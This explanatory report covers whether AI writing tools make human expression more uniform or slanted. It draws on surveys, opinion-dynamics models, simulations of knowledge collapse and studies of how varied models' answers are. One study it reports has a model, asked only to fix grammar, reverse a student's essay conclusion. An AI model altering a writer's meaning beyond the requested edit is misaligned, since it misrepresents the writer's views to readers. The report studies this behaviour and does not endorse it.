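# How AI Systems Narrow or Steer Human Expression, and How AI Content Moderation Should Be Governed

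## How AI systems shape what people say and read

A large language model (called a model in this report) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on models, as do many writing aids, search summaries and moderation tools that reach people who never open a chatbot. A handful of companies build the most popular models, so very large numbers of people now get wording, summaries and answers from the same few sources. Researchers have asked whether this makes what people write and think more alike, and whether it pushes them in one direction. Lawyers and regulators face a related problem when models are used to decide which posts stay online.

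### Where AI comes between a speaker and a reader

"AI mediation" means the use of an AI system to write, alter, explain, rank or remove what one person says before another person reads it. It can begin before the speaker has finished a sentence, as when a phone keyboard suggests "Sounds good!" as a reply to a friend and the sender accepts it with one tap. In drafting, the system writes more of the message. For example, a tenant types a line about a broken boiler and gets back a four-paragraph letter to the landlord. In polishing, the system revises existing text, as when a job applicant asks it to make a cover letter sound more professional.

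Other forms affect what people read. A parent who has missed 80 messages in a school group chat reads a three-line summary, or someone puzzled by a post asks a chatbot to explain it. Chatbots that answer questions go further, because the reader may never see anyone's original words. A voter who asks a chatbot what a ballot measure would do reads one answer instead of the leaflets and articles that many people wrote about it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a summary of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news is 10% worldwide, up from 7%, and that only 4% of users regularly click through to the original sources.

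Moderation software can also flag a comment containing a slur and remove it a minute after it is posted. Ranking is a milder intervention that leaves the comment up but shows it to almost nobody in the feed.

Even polishing a text with AI can change its meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had concluded that since the perks did not outweigh the cons, America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct the grammar, reversed the premise to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". Reversing the comparison went beyond correcting grammar, but the model's input also included an expert's comments on the draft, so the model's own habits may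 not explain every change of this kind.

### How many people use these systems, and how often to write

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of US adults use a chatbot and 24% use one daily. Among all adults, 44% use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 17% use Copilot. Sixty percent read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% could not say whether they did.

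Writing is one of the main uses of ChatGPT. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about a million messages from consumer accounts by topic and found that writing made up 24% of them in July 2025, down from 36% a year earlier. The number of writing requests still rose, from about 160 million a day to more than 600 million, because total traffic grew from about 450 million messages a day to 2.6 billion over roughly the same year. About two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to edit, translate or summarise text that the user supplied, rather than produce something new. Writing was still among the leading uses in OpenAI's August 2026 figures.

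Surveys of the public show less use of AI for writing than the scale of that traffic might suggest. In *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, Fuqua and Townsend report that 40% of 1,144 American adults surveyed in January 2026 had ever used AI to write a paragraph or more, and 44% had used it to revise something of their own. For each task, only 15% used AI at least weekly. Weekly use for revision was more common among people with a bachelor's degree (23%) than among those with a high school education or less (12%). Use is growing, though. In August 2025, the polling company YouGov found that 60% of American adults never wrote with AI. In a later YouGov survey, *Who uses AI to write?*, that share had fallen to 51%, while the share who wrote with AI weekly had risen from 12% to 17%.

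How people use AI in their writing matters as much as how often they use it. In the August 2025 survey, half of those who wrote with AI used it to get ideas and 48% to revise particular sentences. Only 8% sent whole AI-written documents without editing them, which comes to about 3% of all adults. Most users therefore have a chance to undo what the model did to their text, though they may not take it.

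All of these surveys miss AI use that people do not notice, such as a suggested reply on a phone. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) instead examined published text. They ran a detection program over 10,000 English webpages from July 2026 and found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on 10% of them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. The same program flagged about 1% of .com pages collected before ChatGPT came out, when chatbots could have written hardly any of them. That 1% is a baseline, a measure of how much signal would appear without the effect being studied, and claims about AI and uniformity are hard to judge without one.

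### What can become uniform

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what a group of people writes or thinks, whichever way the group shifts. A single edited essay therefore cannot demonstrate it, but the self-driving essays do show the variety that could be lost.

One student wrote that the cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. In Gemini's expanded version, this became "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible reality". The edit changed the style, keeping the student's point but losing some of their personal voice. Another student set out four objections to the cars before supporting them. GPT-5-mini's revision kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. If many writers accept edits like this, readers will see fewer arguments, even where the conclusions don't change.

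Comparing drafts cannot show whether AI help with writing changes the writer's opinions. A student might hand in the edited essay and still believe what the first draft said, so finding out takes a separate kind of experiment. Similar wording also matters less than similar reasoning. A group whose emails all sound alike may have lost some charm and gained some clarity, but when everyone in a group gives the same reason for a policy, the group loses the range of arguments that a debate needs.

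Slant is a shift of the average view in one direction, and it can happen with or without a loss of variety. Suppose five people each write about whether self-driving cars belong on public roads, and a reader rates each text from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). Without AI, the texts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows some possible scores with AI. Spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a text from the group's average.

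| | Positions | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Homogenisation alone | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Slant alone | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Both | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 0.9 |

Comparing only averages would not reveal the problem in the second row, where the strongest opponent and the mildest supporter have both disappeared. Measuring only how similar the texts are would not detect the change in the third row, where everybody has moved a point towards approval and the group is as varied as before. As a remedy, more varied answers would help the group in the second row but not the group in the third.

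### How developers make a model, and where values enter

Training text is the first influence on what a model writes. As Chatterji and colleagues explain, a model is in effect a function that takes a string of words and gives a probability for every word that might come next. The developer adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. Choosing what writing to include, and in what proportions, involves a value judgement. For example, Bestvater and colleagues note that journalists and academics use a lot of em dashes, so a model whose training text over-represents their kind of writing uses more dashes than people typically do. Probably no company intended this, but someone did decide which texts to collect, and such decisions could favour a dialect or a political assumption in the same way.

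At this stage the model can only continue text. Preference tuning is the further training that makes it produce the answers that human or automated raters prefer. Often the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' preferences, and uses it to score the answers of the first. Here the judgement is about who does the rating and what their guidelines call a good answer. Tuning can also exaggerate. Say that 55 raters in 100 prefer a cautious answer to a medical question and 45 prefer a blunt one. The reward model learns to score caution slightly higher, and a model tuned hard enough towards the highest score will be cautious nearly every time. A near-even split among people has become one answer for everybody. (Developers usually hold the tuned model close to its earlier behaviour, which softens this.)

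The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or platform gives a model before any user input. They might instruct the model to keep answers short, avoid taking sides on elections, or trust some sources over others. Each instruction is a choice about how to talk to the public. They can change the prompt without retraining the model, and a change can alter the answers every user gets at once.

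Safety filters block certain kinds of output. Developers build some of these limits into the model during fine-tuning, and many also run a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer. Developers have to decide what counts as harm, and how many harmless requests they will refuse in order to block a dangerous one.

Product designers make the last set of choices, which determine how much effort it takes users to keep their own words. They decide whether a button is labeled "fix spelling" or "improve", whether the software marks its changes or just swaps in the new version, and whether a summary appears above the search results automatically or only on request.

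Because values enter at so many points, readers can't infer much about anyone's intentions from a lopsided answer alone. It might come from a deliberate instruction in the system prompt, or from an accidental skew in the training text that no one at the company has noticed.

### How a platform moderates a post

Content moderation means deciding, under a platform's written rules, whether to remove a post, label it, show it to fewer people or leave it alone. Suppose a platform forbids attacks on people for their religion, and a user posts a joke about a small sect. Another user reports the joke, or an automatic scan flags it. In the older method, engineers have trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) on thousands of posts labelled by hand, and the classifier scores how likely the joke is to break the rule, say 0.8 out of 1. Staff decide in advance what happens at each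 score. The software might remove anything above 0.95 at once, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest.

In policy-as-prompt moderation, a newer method, a platform gives a general-purpose model its written rules and instructs it to apply them to a post. Platforms can combine this with older methods. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is among the companies that use AI in moderation.

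If the platform in this example had set its removal threshold at 0.75 instead of 0.95, it would have caught more real attacks but also deleted the joke. That deletion would have been a false positive, meaning the system treated a permitted post as a violation. In choosing a threshold, the platform therefore judges which mistake is worse. When a post is removed, the author normally gets a notice and can appeal to a second reviewer, human or automated. Appeals repair only part of the damage because authors don't contest every mistake.

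### The homogenisation thesis

The broadest concern is that large language models are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more uniform, and that societies will solve problems less well as a result. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), three researchers at the University of Southern California, argue this in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published as an opinion paper in March 2026. To illustrate differences in reasoning, they cite research on how children group animals. Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped them by shared habitat or dependence on one another, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. Both approaches are valid, and people have more ways of reasoning to draw on when both exist.

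In the proposed feedback loop, training text over-represents some languages and cultures, prediction favours the most common patterns in that text, and preference tuning narrows the output further. People then absorb those patterns into their own writing, which becomes training text for later models. But prediction alone need not narrow anything, because a model that predicted perfectly and drew its words at random in proportion to its predictions would reproduce the variety of its training text. The narrowing has to come from settings that favour the most likely words, from tuning, or from giving a writer with unusual views suggestions that suit the typical writer.

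Sourati and colleagues also expect the convergence to be towards the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations rather than a neutral middle. If they are right, this would affect most ChatGPT users, because more than half of its active users now write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

The claim that AI models narrow human expression and thought is best treated as a hypothesis. For it to hold, models' answers would have to vary less than people's answers to the same questions, and writers would have to keep what the model gives them. The paper cites work in which users tended to pick from suggested continuations instead of writing their own instructions, but that habit may not carry over to other interfaces. The narrowing would also have to appear in published writing, where people use different models for different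 purposes, and any effect on thought would have to last after people stop using the chatbot. The paper acknowledges that long-term studies are missing and that global communication was already reducing the variety of human languages before these models arrived, so a decline since 2022 is not necessarily due to AI. Some of the effects it describes are also welcome, such as faster and friendlier messages.

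Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that people who never use a chatbot will feel pressure to write like those who do, because that style will come to seem more credible. This part of the thesis will be especially hard to check. If Sourati is right, non-users will have started to change too, so a study that compares them with users will understate the effect.

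## Mathematical models of how one AI system could move a population's opinions

If AI also influences people who never use it, comparing them with users cannot measure its whole effect, and researchers have no equivalent society without AI to use as a control. They therefore use mathematical models of how opinions spread to work out what would follow from certain assumptions.

### How opinions settle without AI

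The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, represents each person's opinion on a topic as a number from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). In every round, each person forms a new opinion by taking a weighted average of their starting opinion and the current opinions of the people they listen to. The weight on their starting opinion is their stubbornness, written λ (lambda). If someone with a stubbornness of 0.2 starts at 0.3 and the people they listen to average 0.5, their new opinion is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46.

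Everyone in this model stays at least partly attached to their starting opinion, so the group usually settles into stable disagreement instead of consensus. Researchers have checked the model against experiments with people and against real-world data, which is one reason to build on it.

### Adding an AI system between people

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) extends the model with an AI system that alters each opinion before others see it. LinkedIn offered a similar tool, a button that rewrote users' draft posts, for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026. Pressing the button doesn't change what the writer thinks, but readers take the edited post as the writer's view and average it into their own.

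In the simplest version, the edit moves every opinion the same fraction of the way towards one point:

expressed opinion = m × held opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The AI's pull is 1 − m, and its neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion it passes on unchanged. With a pull of 0.2 and a neutral point of 0.7, the AI moves a post at 0.3 to 0.38 and a post at 0.9 to 0.86. "Neutral" is a technical term here and does not mean fair, since 0.7 is a view in favour.

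Readers now average these expressed opinions instead of the held ones. Substituting the edit into the Friedkin-Johnsen rule splits a reader's new opinion into three parts:

new opinion = λ × own starting opinion + (1 − λ)m × average opinion held by the people they listen to + (1 − λ)(1 − m) × ν

If stubbornness is 0.2 and m is 0.8, the three weights are 0.2, 0.64 and 0.16, which add up to 1. The last term is equivalent to adding one more person whose opinion is always 0.7 and to whom the reader gives a weight of 0.16. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this an "invisible neighbor". Unlike a human neighbour, it is connected to everyone and its opinion never changes.

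### When discussion amplifies the bias

The one-off bias is how far a single round of editing would move the average of people's starting opinions. It equals (1 − m) × (ν − a₀), where a₀ is that starting average. Discussion can enlarge this shift, because an edited post changes the opinion of a reader, who then writes from that new opinion, and the AI edits that post too.

Once the average has stopped moving, putting it into the updating rule must give back the same number. Call the settled average a. Then:

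a = λ × a₀ + (1 − λ) × [m × a + (1 − m) × ν]

Solving for a, and subtracting a₀, gives the total shift:

a − a₀ = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The fraction is the amplification factor. This result requires that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits everyone's posts, and that influence is balanced, meaning the weights given to each person by others add up to the same total. Influence is balanced among friends who influence each other equally, but not in a network with celebrities. Without the AI, the average opinion in such a population would stay where it started.

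The factor is above 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. When m is 0.8, the stubbornness λ must be below about 0.44. The table shows the results for different levels of stubbornness when the one-off bias is 0.04.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Lasting shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.129 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

In the last two rows, discussion shrinks the bias because people keep returning to their initial opinions. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), a related model of errors rather than opinions, uses "contagion" only for cases where social transmission amplifies the distortion instead of weakening it.

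### Slant without homogenisation

Suppose half of a population starts at 0.3 and half at 0.7, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. Stubbornness is 0.2, m is 0.8 and the neutral point is 0.7. The starting average is 0.5, so the one-off bias is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2, and the average settles about 0.089 higher.

| | Group starting at 0.3 | Group starting at 0.7 | Average | Gap |
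|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Settled, without AI | 0.460 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.080 |
| Settled, with AI: opinions held | 0.549 | 0.629 | 0.589 | 0.080 |
| Settled, with AI: opinions expressed | 0.579 | 0.643 | 0.611 | 0.064 |

In this example, ordinary conversation cuts the gap between the groups from 0.4 to 0.08 before any AI is involved. The AI then moves both groups up by the same amount, which leaves the gap unchanged but brings the group that started against the proposal to lean in favour of it. The gap stays the same because everyone hears the same edited average, and the groups differ only in the fifth of each opinion that comes from where they began.

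The gap in what people express falls to 0.064, so the population would look more uniform than it is to someone who could see only the posts. Studies of published text face this problem because they measure what people post, not what they think.

The unchanged gap depends on uniform mixing. If each group instead gives 90% of its attention to its own members, the same formula gives a gap in held opinions of 0.222 without the AI and 0.164 with it, while the average still rises by 0.089. In a clustered society, then, the AI would both slant beliefs and make them somewhat more alike, partly by weakening the reinforcement within each group that keeps the groups apart. Some people would welcome the smaller gap between groups.

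### Simulations on real social networks

Connections in real networks are uneven, and not everyone uses AI to write, so Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the process on a network of 81,306 Twitter users joined by about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line edit with curves fitted to the changes that Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, made when they asked it to improve human-written posts.

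The network and the editing curves came from data, but the researchers assumed the rest. They drew starting opinions from two clusters, around 0.25 and 0.75, and varied the share of users in each. They also varied average stubbornness, which was 0.3 in several of the main runs. In most comparisons, 60% of users had the AI edit every post they wrote, and the other 40% never used it.

Gemma's edits leaned in favour of abortion. When 40% of users started on that side, the population's average opinion stayed against abortion without AI and became more favourable as more users adopted AI. Across the combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift itself was greatest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

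The factor of 8.9 is a maximum, not a forecast. In the simple formula, the factor can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness (λ) of about 0.1 or less. At 0.1, people give nine-tenths of the weight to what they have just read and one-tenth to what they thought before. At a stubbornness of 0.3, the ceiling is about 2.3. The simulated network doesn't follow the formula exactly, but its shift also grew as people became less stubborn. If the bias is tiny, multiplying it by a large factor can still produce only a small shift.

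### Knowledge collapse

The Friedkin-Johnsen model does not represent which opinions are true, so it cannot be used to measure whether a shift in opinion leaves a population better or worse informed. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) presents a model that can. It represents everything worth knowing about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare or eccentric ones in the tails. "Knowledge collapse" is the progressive loss of those tails from what the public knows.

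The simulation has 25 people. In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI-made sample from the middle of it, or do nothing. The first two options are like reading a whole book and reading a two-paragraph summary. The latest 100 samples make up the public's picture of the subject. People earn more when their sample brings that picture closer to the truth, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample earns more.

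This reward gives people a reason to resist collapse, because neglected knowledge becomes more valuable. In Peterson's default setting, the reward was not enough to prevent collapse. The distance between public knowledge and the truth, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. Less knowledge was lost when people adjusted faster to what each source was worth.

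The results depend heavily on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the AI samples came from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. When Peterson widened the limit to two standard deviations, so that the AI missed only the most arcane ideas, the effect was minimal. The second is that a new generation arrived every ten rounds and took the existing public picture for the full range of knowledge. Without generations, the tails thinned but the problem did not keep getting worse. Peterson suggests that AI systems could also act like generations, when one summarises an article that another wrote from a third one's notes.

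*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a similar danger. In its model, people who solve their own problems also add a little to shared knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution on a forum. An AI that gives good personal advice removes the reason to make that effort, so shared knowledge can shrink. This can happen even if the AI's answers are varied, because the loss comes from people no longer doing the work.

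People may also notice when AI answers stop working. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, the finding that copying others, though easier than learning for oneself, need not leave a population better off, because copied knowledge becomes outdated when the world changes. The paradox persisted when people could learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. It disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves.

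### Would several different AI systems help?

Using several different AI systems might protect a population from the narrowing of knowledge that a single system could cause. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a version of this idea on actual language models. They started from model collapse, the decline in quality that occurs when developers repeatedly train a model on its own output.

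The researchers took a fixed amount of Wikipedia text and either trained one small model on all of it or split it among 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model. After training, each copy wrote continuations of passages from its share. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it up again and used it to train the copies for the next round. They repeated this ten times. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

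A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but it then deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly but improved. Four models had the best average performance over all ten rounds. With models almost three times as large, the best number rose to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the AI-written text with real text in each round improved performance, especially for the single model, but had little effect on which number of models did best.

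Part of the benefit may come from training each model on less data, rather than from variety. Splitting the data 16 ways gives each model a sixteenth as much, and once the text is poor, training on less of it does less harm. Hodel and West acknowledge this, but concluded from further tests that the amount of data could not explain the whole difference. The models were also thousands of times smaller than today's leading systems, and the score measured the models' predictions, not people's beliefs. The experiment supports the claim that different models can correct each other's errors when they train on shared output. It leaves open whether a public served by 16 chatbots would know more than a public served by one.

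*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that has no view of its own. It averages people's beliefs, feeds the result back to them and retrains on what they believe next. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased observation of the truth, so the ideal outcome is the plain average of those observations. The danger is that the AI counts some people's observations more than once, directly and again through everyone they have influenced.

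The main finding is that if the AI retrains slowly enough, a developer can choose whose beliefs to count, and how heavily, in a way that improves learning across a wide range of societies, but if it retrains too quickly, no such choice exists. Giving extra weight to a minority's views can improve learning when groups are moderately separated, but may worsen it when they rarely talk to each other. Several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improved learning in every case in the model. Replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic.

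### Does a group need variety to find the truth?

In simulations, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found that a community of scientists could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, though it was also slower to reach the right answer. To see why less information can help, suppose doctors know that treatment A works for half of patients, but don't yet know that a new treatment B works for 55%. In a first trial of 20 patients, B will look worse than A about a quarter of the time. If every doctor hears of the bad result and switches to A, nobody collects any more data on B, and the mistake becomes permanent. But doctors who haven't heard of it will keep using B and may discover that it is better.

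In 2010, Zollman gave the name "transient diversity" to temporary disagreement that helps a community learn. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes it as a period in which a community explores rival theories side by side long enough to identify the best one and converge on it. The diversity has to end, because a community that never converges has not learned the answer. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning about combining two ways of preserving disagreement, limited information and extreme starting beliefs. Together they make the diversity "too stable", and the group does worse than with either alone.

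*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea beyond science. It argues that stubborn individuals, garbled messages and sparse social networks can all help teams solve problems by delaying agreement. If so, an AI system that gives everyone the same plausible answer at the start could do harm even if the answer is usually right, because fewer people would go on to test alternatives.

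But other philosophers doubt that slowing agreement is good general advice. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) argues that limiting communication helps only in particular settings, and that reducing contact between researchers is a poor recommendation for the real world. Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that produce variety also do harm when they delay consensus on a successful theory. In the example, that delay harms patients if B is already clearly better.

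Opinions can also converge because people are learning from each other. If 100 people each estimate a quantity with a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent, the plain average has a typical error of 1. As Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues note, Golub and Jackson proved in 2010 that a large network of people who keep averaging each other's beliefs can get arbitrarily close to the truth, provided that influence is spread widely enough. If one of the 100 people has 30% of the weight in the final average, the typical error rises to about 3. Everyone agrees in both cases, so the amount of agreement doesn't measure how much they have learned.

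Concentrated influence is therefore a better reason to worry about a single AI system than agreement itself. In the worked example above, the AI had a weight of 0.16 in each round but 44% of the influence on the final average, whether or not its neutral point was accurate. On a settled factual question, that influence could leave people better informed. The case for variety is stronger where the evidence is thin and people still need to collect more. None of these models of truth-seeking applies directly to disputes about values, such as abortion, and any objection to the AI's influence there has to rest on who should be doing the persuading.

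### What models of this kind cannot show

Simulation cannot establish how much people actually yield to edited text. People's stubbornness determines whether discussion amplifies or dampens a bias, but Tsirtsis and colleagues chose a value for it instead of measuring it among people reading AI-edited posts. They also assumed that users accept every edit the AI makes to their posts. The effect would be weaker if writers restored their original wording or readers discounted text that sounds like a chatbot. They recommend a large study of users on a real platform.

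The models also don't specify how long a round of updating lasts. It could be a day or a year, so a model can predict where opinions will settle without predicting whether they will do so within anyone's lifetime. In the meantime, elections and scandals would also move opinion, and developers would release new AI models with different leanings. Tsirtsis and colleagues kept the AI fixed.

A single number also leaves out the reasons behind an opinion. Of two people at 0.6 on nuclear power, one may be worried about the climate and the other about energy bills. If an AI gave them both the same reason, both would still be at 0.6. The scores in the editing curves measure how confidently a classifier would label a text "in favour", so a post can score higher because the AI has made it clearer, even if a human reader would find the opinion no stronger.

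## Tests of how varied AI answers are

In Peterson's simulation, the damage to public knowledge depended on how much of the range of ideas the AI left out. Researchers can measure this in real systems, without involving users, by asking a model the same open question many times and comparing its answers.

### Fifty answers to one question

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how varied the answers of more than 70 models were. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times. The requests were chosen from a collection of real chatbot conversations and had no single right answer. One asked for a metaphor about time, and another asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

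The researchers compared the answers by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, so (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

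When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when describing a set of iPhone cases. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

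For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also paired answers at random from the whole pool. Those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2, far below 0.8.

### A more demanding baseline

But most of the random pairs answered different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any sensible writer's answers to the same request would be more alike than such pairs. A blurb for an invented religion has little in common with a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air, whoever writes them. Two answers to the same request share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often a length, even if their ideas are unrelated.

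Their own baseline is how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues gave them the original answers from 43 models, which they sorted by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped answers with similar embeddings. For 15 requests, the model Claude Fable 5 read the answers and named the main idea of each. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, compared with 0.11 for answers to different requests.

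| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by the algorithm | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in the original study, with a setting meant to add variety | 81% | 61% |

A similarity score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair that does gets the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

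Even so, the answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The gap would probably be no smaller under ordinary settings, since Schaeffer and colleagues put the figures for those settings at least as high as those in the last row. Their baseline may also hide some uniformity because it consists entirely of models' answers. If models share a way of writing that people don't, that style raises the baseline too.

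Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap in another of the original measurements. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most alike, and found that these came from about eight different models on average. If no model's answers resembled another's, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, each model would have about an 87.5% chance of appearing in a random draw of 50, so the draw would include about 22 of the 25. Eight is well below 22, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

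### Is time always a river?

In the best-known result from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models' metaphors about time formed two clusters on a two-dimensional plot, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 record everything each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some answers listed several metaphors. In the original answers from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

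So the answers did concentrate on one idea, although the description of two clusters was wrong. The "effective number" of ideas measures how strong this concentration was. It is e raised to the sum of −p × ln p over all the ideas, where p is each idea's share. Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4. The 617 answers that offered just one metaphor contained 11 different ones, but their effective number was 1.86.

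AI answers about time are unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics, and the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% of those about change. It accounted for less than a quarter for each of silence, food, hope, beauty and nature. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the river-and-weaver pattern may oversimplify creative expression, and that similarity scores may not capture all of its variety.

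The metaphor test shows that models repeat themselves, but not whether they do so more than people, because neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. People might choose the river just as often, a metaphor that goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from paid online workers, but left it out because they suspected that AI had written most of it.

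### Comparing models with human writers

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI answers with human answers that predate chatbots. Until 2018, the *New York Times* ran a feature called Room for Debate, in which invited writers answered a question in short essays. The researchers took 195 debates with 1,039 essays and put the same questions to five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families. They used a separate Gemini model to extract each essay's main argument and label which arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, its labels matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

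Their measure, the unique rate, is the share of arguments that match no other argument in the group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculate the rate for samples of equal size. Suppose a group contains n arguments, and argument i overlaps with dᵢ of the others. For samples of size m, the unique rate is the average over all n arguments of:

C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

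Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a given argument in the sample matches none of the others in the sample.

If three of five essays share an argument and the other two are unique, the unique rate for the full group is 2/5, or 0.4. In samples of three, the two unique essays are still always unique. Each of the other three is unique only when neither of its matches is in the sample, which is true for one of the six possible pairs of other essays. The average unique rate in samples of three is therefore (1 + 1 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 5 = 0.5.

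In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In 61 longer forums from the *Boston Review*, a political and literary magazine, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to achieve total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument, while others included one who wrote about religious purification and one who wrote about how standards of cleanliness differ between cultures.

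Models also gave more uniform reasons. Among essays that shared a main argument, Kim and colleagues found that 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to cite specific cases, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, or concrete fixes, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic. Models more often appealed to unnamed research or broad principles. Their essays also had a more fixed structure, opening with the thesis and moving quickly from support to a proposal.

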